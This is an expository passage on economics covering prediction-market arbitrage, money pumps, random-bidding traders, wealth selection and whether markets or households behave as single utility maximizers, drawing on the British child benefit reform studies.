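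Another test of accuracy is whether a trader who trusted some forecast would have made money by betting at the market's prices. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) applies this test to Polymarket and to Kalshi, a rival exchange. No poll-based model would have made a trader money against Kalshi in any group of presidential contests. A trader who believed Polymarket's prices would have earned 73 cents per dollar against Kalshi in the national presidential contests, but would have lost money in the races for governor. Because these bets were risky, the results are evidence about how accurate the prices were, but they don't show that anyone could have made a certain profit on either exchange.

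Inexploitability also differs from zero economic profit. A business earns zero economic profit when its revenue just covers its costs, including what its owners' time and money could have earned elsewhere. The owner of the only well in town may earn large profits in a market that no outsider can money-pump. Arbitrageurs who spend all their revenue on staff and computers earn zero economic profit, even though other traders keep losing money to them.

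Competition can still protect individual traders. In *Safety in Markets*, Laibson and Yariv proved that no consumer in a competitive economy makes a series of trades that strictly reduces what they own, even if they have unusual preferences that a monopolist could have exploited. An earlier version (Yariv and Laibson, 2004) found that transaction costs weaken this protection, but only for people who are wrong about their own future behavior.

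### How much money arbitrageurs take

Prediction markets are a good place to look for real money pumps, because the value of a full set of tickets is certain. If exactly one candidate can win, a set with one ticket on each candidate pays $1 in total. A trader can therefore profit, whoever wins, by buying a set for less than $1 or by creating one for $1 and selling its tickets for more.

In *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025) estimated that traders made about $39.6 million from such gaps in Polymarket markets that closed between April 2024 and April 2025. They grouped each account's trades into windows of up to an hour and counted a profit when the combined price of the tickets was wrong. About $29 million came from questions with several possible answers, and about $10.6 million came from trading both sides of a single yes-or-no question. Less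 than $0.1 million came from gaps between separate but logically related questions. The most successful account made $2 million.

Much of this profit probably wasn't risk-free. A trader who buys one side of a bet and waits half an hour to buy the other can lose money if the price moves. Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, applied a stricter test to 259 million trades. They counted a profit only if the trader assembled a full set within ten minutes, or bought tickets and converted them within about ten seconds using a tool that Polymarket provides. Their total was $1.12 million, including a small sample from Polymarket's earlier trading system. For the twelve months that Saguillo and colleagues studied, the total was $291,424, about one-hundredth of the earlier estimate for questions with several answers. The stricter test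 misses some real arbitrage by design, but its figure is closer to what an outsider could have made without risk.

Gebele and colleagues found that price gaps on Polymarket were much more common when traders could not close them with the conversion tool. In a race between A, B and C, a ticket against A and a ticket against B together pay $1 if A or B wins and $2 if C wins, the same as $1 plus a ticket on C. The tool lets traders immediately exchange the two tickets for the dollar and the ticket on C, but not the reverse. In a sample of hours from April and May 2026, traders could have closed 36 gaps with the tool, while 2,098 would have needed the reverse exchange. Of the 624 gaps the researchers timed, 366 lasted at least 50 minutes.

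These long-lasting gaps are less attractive than they look because a trader without the tool has to hold the tickets until the event is over. A full set that costs 98 cents and pays $1 in six months earns about 4% a year, which a savings account might match. If a dollar now and a dollar in six months are different goods, the buyer's profit is interest on a loan rather than free money. Where traders can use the tool, competition has cut the median profit per conversion from about $1 in the first half of 2024 to about 8 cents by early 2026.

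Cheng, Yang and Zou (2026), in *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, directly examined the offers open to traders in 75 million snapshots from 173 basketball games. They found only seven usable gaps between the two sides of a single bet, which lasted a median of 3.6 seconds. Their system checked prices every 3.6 to 5.5 seconds, so it would have missed many shorter gaps. Even these seven may be data errors. When Gebele and colleagues rebuilt both sides of Polymarket's order books from 308 million messages, the sides matched exactly except for 20 isolated glitches.

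Inconsistent prices between related bets were more common. A team that wins by at least two points has also won, so a ticket on that margin should never cost more than a ticket on the win. Cheng and colleagues found 290 cases in which a trader could profit from prices that broke this rule, with a median return of about 1%. In 77% of them, the offers covered only about 15 tickets on average, so a trader would have earned roughly 15 cents at the median return.

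The largest lasting gaps are between exchanges. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, matched more than 100,000 events across ten platforms and found that about 6% had a counterpart on another platform. Even among the most heavily traded matches, prices typically stayed 2–4% away from the point where arbitrage would stop being profitable, after trading costs. A trader who buys "yes" on one platform and "no" on another can't cancel the positions against each other, so must keep money in both until the event is decided. The contracts' terms may also differ. Kalshi's market on New York's highest temperature uses a weather station in Central Park, while Polymarket's uses LaGuardia Airport, so a trader who bets "yes" on one and "no" on the other could lose both bets. Polymarket alone is close to inexploitable, but Polymarket and Kalshi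 together are less so, because traders cannot cheaply close the gaps between them.

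## Checking the traders when they are not maximizers themselves

The proof that an outsider cannot shrink a market's holdings relies on transitive preferences, but it doesn't use expected utilities or require traders to rank every pair of bundles. So a market can be inexploitable even if none of its traders maximizes expected utility.

Suppose Erin can't rank ten peppers against ten mushrooms. She keeps whichever she has and accepts only bundles she finds at least as good, and the proof requires nothing more of her. Someone who chooses as people do in Allais's example can also belong to the market, as long as every trade is for goods they are certain to get. Their choices violate Independence, but that rule applies only to lotteries, and this market has no lotteries.

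### Who pays for an inconsistent trader

Transitivity is harder to do without. Suppose Carol owns a pepper and has cyclic preferences like the coffee drinker's. She would pay a penny to swap a pepper for a mushroom, a mushroom for an olive, or an olive for a pepper. An outsider who makes all three trades with her takes three cents out of the market. Alice and Bob, who trade in the same market, still own what they owned before, so Carol bears the whole loss.

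Alice could do this to Carol before any outsider arrives. If Alice owns the mushroom and the olive, and doesn't care which of the three items she gives up, she will always accept another swap that Carol wants. This market never reaches an efficient allocation, but the pennies Carol pays stay inside it. If Bob also has spare vegetables and competes for Carol's business, the price of a swap falls towards zero and she cycles through the items for almost nothing. Laibson and Yariv's result about competitive economies describes this kind of protection.

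A trader who violates Independence can be pumped once outcomes are uncertain. Suppose someone will draw a number from 1 to 100, and will announce whether it is above 34 before revealing the number itself. Dan can hold one of two claims:

- The safe claim pays $2,400 if the number is 34 or lower.
- The risky claim pays $2,500 if the number is 33 or lower.

Before the draw, Dan prefers the risky claim, as many people do in the second of Allais's choices. But if he hears that the number is 34 or lower, the safe claim becomes a sure $2,400, and he prefers that to a 33-in-34 chance of $2,500. At either point, he would pay $1 to swap the other claim for the one he prefers.

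Dan starts with the safe claim. Before the announcement, an outsider charges him $1 to swap it for the risky claim. If the number is above 34, both claims are worthless and Dan has lost $1. Otherwise, the outsider charges him another $1 to swap the claims back, and Dan ends up with his original claim and $2 less. The outsider profits whatever the number is, and all of the profit comes from Dan.

The inexploitability proof doesn't cover Dan because it assumes that each trader keeps the same ranking from the first trade to the last, and his ranking of the two claims reverses at the announcement. An expected-utility maximizer's ranking would stay the same, because ruling out the numbers above 34 multiplies the expected utility of both claims by the same factor (with the utility of winning nothing set at zero). If all trading ended before the announcement, Dan would be as safe from exploitation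 as anyone else.

Like the coffee drinker, Dan could avoid the loss by foreseeing the second swap and refusing the first, but foresight doesn't protect him from every scheme. If he already held the risky claim and expected to give it up after the announcement, he would pay the outsider a penny not to offer the swap.

### Traders who bid at random

The proof also needs an efficient starting allocation, which seems to demand more skill, since somebody has to find all the worthwhile trades. *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (Gode and Sunder, 1993) tested how much skill this takes by replacing people with programs that bid at random. The work grew out of a course on program trading at Carnegie Mellon University. Sunder (2023) recalls in *The importance of structural rationality* that the students wanted their trading programs to compete against one by their teacher.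 Gode and Sunder wrote a one-line strategy, which did so well that they spent months looking for a bug.

Each market had six buyers and six sellers. Buyers knew privately what each unit was worth to them, and sellers knew privately what each unit would cost them. Anyone could post a price, and when a buyer's bid met a seller's offer, the two traded at whichever price was posted first. Each trade cancelled all the other quotes. Economists call this system a continuous double auction. Gode and Sunder ran it with business students and with two kinds of program, neither of which remembered or learned anything. The unconstrained programs quoted any whole number from 1 to 200 with equal probability. The constrained programs also quoted at random, but never at a price that would lose them money.

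The main measure was allocative efficiency, which is the traders' total gain as a share of the largest possible. *Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012) reports that the students and the constrained programs both came close to 99%, while the unconstrained programs stayed below 90%. Not trading at a loss accounted for most of the difference.

An outsider can collect whatever gain the traders miss. Tubaro (2009), in *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?*, gives an example in which nobody trades at a loss but the traders miss most of the possible gain. Five buyers value a unit at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and five sellers would accept at least 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1 for one. If they pair off in that order, each pair gains 1, for a total of 5. If the three buyers with the highest values had traded with the three sellers with the lowest figures, the total would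 have been 15. Suppose each seller's figure is what a unit is worth to them. After the bad trades, an outsider could buy a unit from the buyer who values it at 2 and sell it to the seller who values it at 9. By also buying from the buyer at 4 and selling to the seller at 7, the outsider could make a total profit of almost 10, which is the entire gain the traders missed.

Auction rules make such pairings unlikely, because high bids take priority and people who value a good highly tend to bid high. Sunder reports that with random bidders, this priority guarantees an expected efficiency of at least 75% in a simple auction. To see why, suppose a seller has one unit that costs nothing. One buyer values it at $1, and a large crowd of others value it at b dollars, where b is less than 1. Everyone bids at random between zero and their own value. Somebody in the crowd will bid almost b, so the first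 buyer wins only by bidding more than b, which has probability 1 − b. If someone in the crowd wins, the gain is b instead of 1. The expected efficiency is therefore

(1 − b) × 1 + b × b = 1 − b + b²,

which is lowest at b = 1/2, where it equals 3/4. Rivals who value the unit much less rarely win it, and rivals who often win value it nearly as much. Letting sellers quote prices too raises the worst case to 81%, but stopping after a single round of quotes lowers it to 50%.

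Gode and Sunder treated the rule against losses as a budget constraint that the market imposes. Gjerstad and Shachat reject this reading in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*. A market can stop buyers from bidding money they don't have, but it can't stop them from paying more than a good is worth to them, because those values are private. The traders have to apply the rule against losses themselves, and the constrained programs do almost nothing else. This objection is convincing, and it brings the experiments closer to the inexploitability proof, whose veto rule also requires traders to refuse whatever makes them worse off.

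The high efficiency also depends on details of the auction. LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari (2011), in *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior*, simulated 200 random traders with one unit each to buy or sell. Efficiency averaged 91% when each trade cancelled all outstanding quotes and traders could quote again, but only 50% when quotes stayed in place and each trader had one chance to quote. Sunder adds that efficiency declines when traders hold stocks of goods between several linked markets. In markets where people exchange two goods, as Alice and Bob do, random traders almost always reach an efficient allocation.

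Prices vary more among random traders than among people. Gjerstad and Shachat found that the standard deviation of prices within a trading period had a median of 8.53 for random traders and 1.70 for people. Random traders' prices tend to settle towards the end of a period, but only because the traders with the most to gain usually trade early and leave.

Brewer, Huang and colleagues (1999), in *On the Behavioral Foundations of the Law of Supply and Demand*, removed this effect. Whenever a participant used up a chance to gain from trade, the experimenters immediately gave the same chance to someone else, so supply and demand never ran down. Prices among the human participants still settled. In one stretch of trading, their variance fell from 85.5 over the first 100 trades to 6.5 over the last 93. Prices among random traders never settled, even over about 1.5 million simulated trades in each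 setup. An outsider could profit from such a market by waiting for a low offer, buying, and reselling to the next high bidder. This would keep working as long as new chances to trade arrived, because the random traders would not learn from it. A market of random traders can be nearly efficient at the close and still be easy to exploit during trading.

### Whether bad forecasters lose their money

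Foolish traders might matter less if they lose their wealth to sensible ones. According to the market selection hypothesis, competition takes wealth away from traders with inaccurate beliefs. Blume and Easley (2006) explain this in *The Market Organism* with an example that works like Alice and Bob's bet on rain, repeated daily.

Alice and Bob again start with $100 each and put the chance of rain at 70% and 30%. Their logarithmic utility leads them to put a share of their stake on rain equal to the probability they give it. The price of a $1 ticket on rain is then the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth. It starts at 50 cents. If it rains, Alice has $140 and Bob $60, and the next day's price is

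(0.7 × 0.7) + (0.3 × 0.3) = 0.58.

After one rainy day, a statistician who began undecided between the two forecasts would also think Alice's was 70% likely to be right and rain the next day 58% likely. The price follows Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs, even though neither trader has changed their mind.

Each rainy day multiplies Alice's wealth relative to Bob's by 7/3, and each dry day multiplies it by 3/7. Suppose the true chance of rain is 60%, and a month has 18 rainy days and 12 dry ones. Alice then has (7/3)⁶, or about 161, times as much as Bob, who is left with $1.23 of their $200. The price is close to 70 cents, which is too high. It would be exactly right if Alice had three-quarters of the money, but her share grew past that. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* describes the general problem that a market, by selecting the most accurate trader, loses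 the accuracy it could have had from opposite errors cancelling out.

Patience matters as well as accuracy. In Blume and Easley's model, each trader has a survival index,

log β − Σ p log(p/q).

Here β is the discount factor, which is how much the trader values utility tomorrow relative to utility today. The sum runs over the possible outcomes, where p is the true probability of each and q is the trader's estimate. The sum is zero for perfect beliefs and grows as they get worse. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market eventually consumes almost nothing. Alice's sum is about 0.023 and Bob's is 0.192. But if Alice's discount factor were 0.99, she would still outlast a trader who knew that the chance of rain was 60% and had a discount factor of 0.96, because she would save more each day.

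Selection can also be very slow. Suppose two equally patient traders put the chance of rain at 60% and 62%, and the first is right. The second trader's wealth will take about 2,700 days, on average, to fall to a tenth of the first's.

The result depends on further conditions. *Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics* (Blume and Easley, 2010) states that markets select for correct beliefs when people can trade claims on every outcome, are equally patient, and have limited total consumption. Selection can fail if some claims are missing, if consumption grows too fast, or if patience and beliefs are correlated. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) showed that when claims are missing, attitudes to risk can also affect who survives. Kogan, Ross and colleagues proved that selection works if either the traders' endowments or their relative risk aversion is bounded,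 and that this result cannot be extended much further. Future wages are an example of a missing claim. Bob can't sell most of his future pay, so even after a bad month he has new money to bet.

A more serious limit is that the traders in these models all maximize expected utility. The results show which maximizers survive, so they are not evidence that markets eliminate traders who don't maximize. Carol would lose wealth as long as somebody charged her for swaps. But a trader who turns down every swap they cannot rank gives nobody an easy profit, so competition may not eliminate them.

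### Traders who would rather not trade

The economist Truman Bewley developed the standard model of such a trader. Hill explains in *Incomplete preferences and confidence* (2016) that Bewley kept the usual axioms except Completeness and replaced the trader's single set of odds with a range. The trader prefers one option to another only if it is better at all the odds in the range, and otherwise tends to stay with what they have.

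Suppose Erin thinks the chance of rain is somewhere from 40% to 60%, while Frank thinks it is somewhere from 50% to 70%. For stakes small enough that only average winnings matter, they trade $1 rain tickets as follows:

| | Buys below | Sells above |
|---|---|---|
| Erin | 40 cents | 60 cents |
| Frank | 50 cents | 70 cents |
| The two as a market | 50 cents | 60 cents |

Erin and Frank will not trade with each other, because Frank will not pay more than 50 cents for a ticket and Erin will not accept less than 60. Every price from 50 to 60 cents is an equilibrium, since nobody wants to buy or sell. At 45 cents, Frank would want to buy tickets that Erin wouldn't sell, and at 65 cents, Erin would want to sell tickets that Frank wouldn't buy. Their preferences don't determine a single price within that range, and each ticket stays with whoever already owns it.

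An outsider who sells Frank and Erin opposite sides of the bet will lose money. Frank pays at most 50 cents for a ticket on rain and Erin pays at most 40 cents for one on dry weather, so the outsider collects at most 90 cents and has to pay out $1. The outsider can profit only if one trader's lowest estimate of the chance of rain is above another's highest.

Erin's vague beliefs protect her only while she refuses offers she cannot rank. If she sold a ticket for 45 cents and bought it back for 55, she would lose 10 cents, even though each trade would have been no worse than doing nothing under some of the odds she considers possible.

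Hill argues that people may also hesitate more when the stakes are higher. Suppose someone has seen nine black balls and six white ones drawn from an urn. They might accept a bet that wins $15 on black and loses $10 on white, but be unable to decide about the same bet at 100,000 times the stakes. They might even accept each of 100,000 small increases to the bet without preferring the final bet to no bet. This violates Transitivity as well as Independence, so the inexploitability proof doesn't apply.

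The additions still don't form a money pump. If black has a 60% chance, each addition gains $5 on average, and a series of trades that all raise average winnings at the same odds can't end in a certain loss. But an outsider can lead the person, in small steps, to risk a million dollars that they would not have risked all at once.

### Traders as small markets

Wentworth suggested to Soares that the people who trade in a market may themselves be better modeled as small markets than as maximizers. Soares replied that sufficiently capable agents would not behave this way, so the suggestion mainly applies to people and other existing traders.

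*The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau, 2006) extends the committee result of Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok to agents whose probabilities are unsettled as well as their utilities. Nau notes that incomplete preferences can arise because a person has limited powers of discrimination or because several people disagree, so a trader's refusal to swap doesn't show which of these is the cause.

Some behavior would count against the suggestion. Carol can't be a small market of consistent members with vetoes, because they would never all agree to a series of swaps that cost three cents and left them with the same pepper. Dan can't be a committee of expected-utility maximizers with fixed tastes and fixed beliefs about the draw. He was willing to pay for a swap in each direction, but members who all preferred the risky claim before the announcement would all still prefer it afterwards. Allais's original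 choices are weaker evidence against such a committee, since people had to pick something and may have been unable to rank the options.

Evidence that a trader is made up of competing drives would have to come from inside the trader. In the pepper market, the same total holdings led to different choices when wealth was distributed differently. A psychologist could perhaps test for something similar in a person by checking whether the drive the person last acted on predicts which swaps they accept when their possessions are the same. If the person stopped refusing swaps after getting more information or more time to think, missing knowledge would be a better explanation for the refusals.

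If Alice turned out to be a small market, her choices over her own goods might depend on their history, and the inexploitability proof would no longer apply to her as a single trader. It would apply if we counted her parts as the traders, provided that each part met the proof's conditions and the parts had already made every worthwhile trade with each other.

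## Finding out whether one utility function fits the whole market

A market may not act as a maximizer even if every trader in it does. Economists often assume that it will, and describe an economy by a representative agent, a single imagined maximizer whose choices match those of the whole market. This works if the traders would all spend an extra dollar in the same way, because then it doesn't matter who is rich. It also works if how much each trader's tastes count stays fixed. Otherwise, there is no general reason to expect it to work.

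### Spending an extra dollar in the same way

Suppose Alice and Bob live on money incomes and buy peppers and mushrooms in shops. Alice spends two-thirds of any extra dollar on peppers, and Bob spends one-third. If Bob gives Alice $30, she spends $20 more on peppers and he spends $10 less. Together they spend $10 more on peppers, although their total income and the prices haven't changed. A single consumer with that total income would have had no reason to buy anything different.

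Chiappori and Ekeland (2011) explain in *New Developments in Aggregation Economics* that a group's purchases depend only on prices and its total income if and only if every member, rich or poor, would divide an extra dollar among the goods in the same way. When this condition holds, the group also buys what a single maximizer would buy. Giovanni Battista Antonelli worked out the condition in 1886, but economists now mostly know it from papers that W. M. Gorman published in 1953 and 1961.

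Gorman's condition allows some differences in taste. Alice can need ten peppers a week and Bob ten mushrooms, as long as they divide their remaining money in the same proportions. The condition also holds if everyone would put an extra dollar into the same good, such as savings. People who spend a few dollars a week on peppers out of a large income may roughly do this, so the market for a minor good could resemble one maximizer even if the whole economy does not.

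Surveys of household spending are strong evidence that the whole economy doesn't meet the condition. Economists have relaxed it by replacing total income with a figure that also reflects income inequality. A representative agent can then exist even if people change their spending patterns as they get richer, but people still need nearly identical tastes, which Alice and Bob don't have.

### What survives when we add up the traders

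In the early 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein approached the problem from the other side. If we know only that every trader is a maximizer, what can we conclude about the market? Sonnenschein asked this about excess demand, which is the amount of each good that the traders would like to own at given prices, minus the amount they already own. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, lists three properties that carry over from individuals to the market:

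- Excess demand is continuous, so a tiny change in prices never makes it jump.
- Its total value is zero, because traders have to pay for what they want to buy with things they are willing to sell.
- Only relative prices matter, so doubling every price changes nothing.

Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu soon proved that no other properties carry over. Debreu showed that for any pattern of excess demand with these three properties, some group of ordinary maximizers would produce it. The group needs only as many traders as there are goods, and it reproduces the pattern at all prices above a minimum that can be set as close to zero as we like.

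This freedom exists because a price change also redistributes wealth. A higher price for peppers discourages people from buying them, but it also makes pepper owners richer, which gives their tastes more influence on what the market buys. Depending on the traders' tastes and possessions, these effects can add up to almost anything. The market may choose one bundle when it could have had another, and later do the reverse, as Alice and Bob did between Monday and Tuesday. Kirman and Koch proved that even traders with identical preferences and almost identical incomes can produce any pattern with the three properties.

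The Sonnenschein-Mantel-Debreu theorem describes what could happen, so it is not evidence that any particular market lacks a utility function. Real markets may be much more orderly. Werner Hildenbrand proved that if everyone has the same tastes, and each higher income bracket contains fewer people than the one below, then the market's purchases move in the opposite direction to prices, even if some individuals' purchases don't. British and French data on family spending suggest that real economies behave this way. But with three or more goods, a market can follow this pattern and still have no utility function.

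A market can lack a utility function even if nobody's income changes when prices do. *Aggregation and Market Demand* (Chiappori and Ekeland, 1999) shows this for traders who each have a fixed amount of money to spend. If there are at least as many traders as goods, almost any smooth pattern of total purchases that uses up the traders' money could still come from a group of maximizers, at least for prices close to some starting point. This is true however the money is divided among them. The result answered Sonnenschein's question about this case, which had been open for about 25 years.

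An observer who can see what each trader owns can test whether the traders are maximizers. Donald Brown and Rosa Matzkin derived conditions that individual holdings and equilibrium prices must satisfy if they are, and real data could violate those conditions. Chiappori and Ekeland note in their review that someone who sees only the totals cannot run such a test.

### A representative of the same type as the people

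Most economists who use a representative agent don't start from anybody's actual demand. They choose a type of utility function that seems reasonable for a person and apply it to the whole economy. Jackson and Yariv (2018), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, asked when a population of such people could have a representative of the same type. They required the representative's utility from the average holding to equal the weighted average of the people's utilities, for every possible allocation:

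V(Σ λᵢxᵢ; ā) = Σ λᵢV(xᵢ; aᵢ).

Here xᵢ is what person i holds, aᵢ is a number that describes the person, such as their patience or aversion to risk, and λᵢ is the person's weight. The weights add up to 1, and ā is the number that describes the representative. Jackson and Yariv proved that this is possible only if

V(x; a) = c · x + h(a).

This means a tenth pepper adds as much utility as the first, and everyone values peppers and mushrooms at the same rates, given by c. People can differ only in the constant h(a), which doesn't affect their choices.

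Logarithmic utility, for example, fails even with two identical people and equal weights. If they have 1 and 9 peppers, their average utility is (ln 1 + ln 9)/2 = ln 3. If they have 5 peppers each, it is ln 5. The average holding is 5 in both cases, so average utility is not a function of the average holding.

This result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. The equation has to hold for every allocation, including wasteful ones that traders would quickly trade away. The representative also has to be of the same type as the people, which can rule out consistent groups. Relative risk aversion, for example, measures how much someone dislikes betting a given fraction of what they have. Suppose two people share everything they consume, and one always has a relative risk aversion of 0.2 and the other 0.8. By Jackson and Yariv's formula, the equal-weighted average of their utilities has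 a relative risk aversion of 0.5 when consumption is 1, but only about 0.24 when it is 100, so nobody with constant relative risk aversion can represent them. But the average is still a utility function, and a couple who maximized it would be as coherent as any single person.

### Why there is no general theorem

In the 2020s Thomas Kwa and Ryan Kidd, who work on AI safety, searched the economics literature for a theorem that markets have no coherent utility function of any kind, but did not find one. Economists mostly study representative agents to simplify models or measure welfare, so they ask whether a function of a convenient form exists. Gorman's condition is about purchases that depend only on total income, and Jackson and Yariv's is about a function of average holdings. A market could fail both and still maximize something else, such as a function of its full allocation.

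A market in which everybody shares Alice's utility function has a utility function over its total holdings, so a theorem that no market has one would be false. The proved claims all come with conditions. If traders would spend extra money differently from one another, total income and prices are not enough to predict their combined purchases. Groups of utility maximizers can produce patterns of demand that fit no utility function. The pepper market has no utility function over its total holdings.

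### One maximizer while the weights stay put

The pepper market does have a utility function as long as its welfare weights stay the same. Takashi Negishi showed in 1960 that, for some choice of weights, a competitive equilibrium maximizes a joint utility, the weighted sum of the traders' utilities. If Alice's weight is w and Bob's is 1 − w, the sum is

w × (Alice's utility) + (1 − w) × (Bob's utility).

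To turn this into a function of the totals, suppose the market owns P peppers and M mushrooms, and divide them so that the sum is as large as possible:

1. The logarithm of Alice's peppers appears in the sum multiplied by 2w/3, and the logarithm of Bob's peppers multiplied by (1 − w)/3.
2. The best division gives each trader peppers in proportion to these multipliers, so Alice gets a fraction 2w/(1 + w) of them.
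3. For mushrooms the multipliers are w/3 and 2(1 − w)/3, so Alice gets a fraction w/(2 − w) of them.
4. Putting these shares back into the sum gives, apart from a constant that depends only on w, the joint utility

((1 + w)/3) ln P + ((2 − w)/3) ln M.

With 90 of each good and w = 0.8, Alice gets 80 peppers and 60 mushrooms, which is state 1. With w = 0.2, she gets 30 peppers and 10 mushrooms, which is state 2. Dividing the slopes of the joint utility gives the price of a mushroom in peppers,

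((2 − w)/(1 + w)) × (P/M),

which is 2/3 at w = 0.8 and 1.5 at w = 0.2, as before. The function also explains why the market changed its answer to the outsider who offered one pepper for one mushroom. At w = 0.8 the joint utility is 0.6 ln P + 0.4 ln M, and the swap raises it. At w = 0.2 it is 0.4 ln P + 0.6 ln M, and the swap lowers it.

In this market, w is Alice's share of the total wealth because of the particular logarithmic utilities that Alice and Bob have. With most other utility functions, the weights that match a given division of wealth also depend on prices, which is why Chiappori and Ekeland could find so much freedom even with fixed incomes.

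Every efficient market looks like a single maximizer at any one moment. Jamilov's Oxford lecture notes, *Heterogeneous Agents in Macroeconomics* (2023), go through a version of George Constantinides's argument for this. We start from an equilibrium, find the weights on consumers' utilities that match it, and use them to build a joint utility function for total consumption. If we replace all the consumers with one agent who has this utility function and owns everything, the equilibrium prices stay the same. But the weights came from that equilibrium, so we would get a different agent if wealth were divided differently. Chiappori and Ekeland make the same point about any group that makes efficient decisions. It acts as a single decision maker if its weights are constant, but generally not if they change with prices or incomes.

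Even ordinary trade shifts the weights a little. Suppose a group in state 1 had fixed w at 0.8. It would take the outsider's pepper for a mushroom and divide the new total of 91 peppers and 89 mushrooms in the old proportions. Alice would be better off, but Bob would have about 10.1 peppers and 29.7 mushrooms, and he prefers his original 10 and 30, so he would veto the trade. In the actual market, either Alice or Bob makes the swap alone, and Alice's weight falls to about 0.799 if she does and 0.797 if he does. The veto rule therefore doesn't let this market keep its weights exactly constant. That would require an agreement that Bob would honour even when it left him worse off.

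These shifts are too small to matter over a few trades. Larger ones come from gifts, inheritances, taxes and bets. For example, Alice's bet with Bob raised her share of their money from 50% to 70% after one rainy day.

### When the representative disagrees with everyone

A representative agent can buy exactly what a market buys and still have preferences that don't reflect what is good for the traders. Kirman describes an example by Michael Jerison in which two people each receive a fixed share of their combined income. Their representative agent prefers situation A to situation B, but both people prefer what they get in B.

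The representative prefers A to B even though the market never turned down B. Both people choose the best bundle they can afford, so if they prefer their bundles in B, those bundles must have been too expensive for them in A. B's totals were therefore too expensive for the market as a whole in A. The representative's preference for A comes from how the market chooses at other prices, which connect A to B through a series of comparisons.

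This cannot happen if the group maximizes a weighted sum of its members' utilities with fixed, positive weights, because the sum is higher in B when both people are better off there. So anyone who uses a representative agent to judge a policy needs to know whether its utility function was built from the members' own utilities or only fitted to their combined purchases. Kirman adds that a policy often changes how income is divided, so a representative that fitted the economy before the policy may not fit it afterwards.

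### Moving wealth between members

The joint utility formula suggests testing whether a group is a single maximizer by moving wealth from one member to another and seeing whether the group's choices change. If Alice's share of the wealth in the pepper market fell from 0.8 to 0.7, the price of a mushroom would rise from about 0.67 to 0.76 peppers. If the group maximized a single function of its total holdings, the price would stay the same, because the transfer doesn't change the total.

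If the group's choices change, that rules out such a function, provided that nothing else changed. If the choices stay the same, the members might have similar tastes, so that it makes no difference who has the money, or they might have an arrangement that cancels out the transfer, such as a common purse. We can find out which by looking at what each member consumes. If Alice loses $100 and cuts her spending by $100, while the group as a whole still buys the same things, she and Bob have similar tastes. If they share the loss in the same way whichever of them suffers it, they are pooling their wealth, as a group with fixed weights would.

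Economists have mostly tried this test on families, where they call the prediction of a single maximizer "income pooling." Families have more reason to pool their money than strangers on a stock exchange do, so if families fail the test, we should not expect an ordinary market to pass it.

### From the wallet to the purse

A British reform in the late 1970s came close to the ideal experiment. Until 1977 the government supported children partly through a tax allowance, which usually raised the father's take-home pay. By 1979 it had replaced the allowance with child benefit, a cash payment to the mother. According to a written answer in Hansard (1981), the record of the British Parliament, the tax allowance and cash payments for two children were together worth 6.8% to 8.1% of average manual earnings in 1976–77, depending on the children's ages. The reform moved an amount equal to about 6%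 of an average family's spending from fathers to mothers.

Lundberg, Pollak and Wales (1997), in *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?*, looked for the effect in a national survey of family spending. They concentrated on clothing because it is easy to tell who it is for. If families pooled their income, the reform would not have affected how they divided their spending. But they found strong evidence that spending on women's and children's clothing rose relative to men's at about the time of the reform.

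Their data were averages for groups of families, but Jennifer Ward-Batts later repeated the study with data on individual households. According to *British tax credit simplification, the intra-household distribution of income and family consumption* (Fisher, 2015), Ward-Batts's estimates imply that spending on women's clothing rose by about 22% and spending on men's clothing fell by about 43%. Families also spent a larger share of their income on toys, pocket money and meals out, and a smaller share on cigars, pipe tobacco and snuff.

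The main doubt is whether the reform caused these changes. Hotchkiss (2005), in *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?*, replicated the original finding but also found that childless couples, who received no child benefit, began spending relatively more on women's clothing. A change in fashion or prices could have affected both groups. Hotchkiss concluded that the evidence could not rule out either pooling or bargaining between husbands and wives. But Ward-Batts found no similar shift among childless married couples in the household data, which contain more detail than group averages. This strengthens the case against pooling, though the case still rests on one reform in a decade when much else was changing.

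Another possible explanation is that the reform changed the name of the money as well as who received it. *Who benefits from Child Benefit?* (Blow, Walker and Zhu, 2006) describes a Dutch study by Kooreman, which suggested that parents spend more of a payment on children's clothes if it is called child benefit. But in Britain between 1980 and 2000, when the benefit always went to mothers, Blow and colleagues estimated that couples with one child spent more than half of an extra pound of it on alcohol if the change was unexpected. They found no such effect for expected changes, and took this as a sign that parents protect spending on their children from surprises by adjusting spending on themselves. If so, families may respond to how a payment changes as well as to who receives it, and a clean test of whether the recipient matters would have to keep the name and the timing the same.

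Fisher repeated the test in a different period, using a second British reform. Before 2003, low-paid couples with children usually received their tax credits in the father's wages. The government then moved a large part of this money to the child's main carer, and 87% of these payments to couples went to the woman. The payment was worth about 8% of weekly spending for a two-child family. Using a sample of 3,757, Fisher compared low-income couples, whom the reform affected most, with middle-income couples.

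This time spending on clothing did not clearly change. Fisher estimated that it rose 14.5% for women's clothing and 4.7% for men's, both well within statistical error. But the low-income couples spent about 34% less on gambling than they would otherwise have done, and more on toys and home improvements. Fisher suggests that clothes had become too cheap to argue about, since their share of household spending had fallen from about 12% to 5%. That is plausible, but Fisher tested 14 kinds of spending, so a few significant results could be due to chance. The study is weaker evidence against pooling than the findings from the 1970s, and it shows that a test can miss a transfer's effect by looking at the wrong goods.

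Results from other countries are mixed too. In South Africa, Esther Duflo found that girls were better nourished when their grandmothers received larger pensions, but pensions paid to men had no significant effect. Fisher cites a study from Brazil that found evidence of pooling. Some families may pass the test while others fail it, so results for one group may not hold for another.

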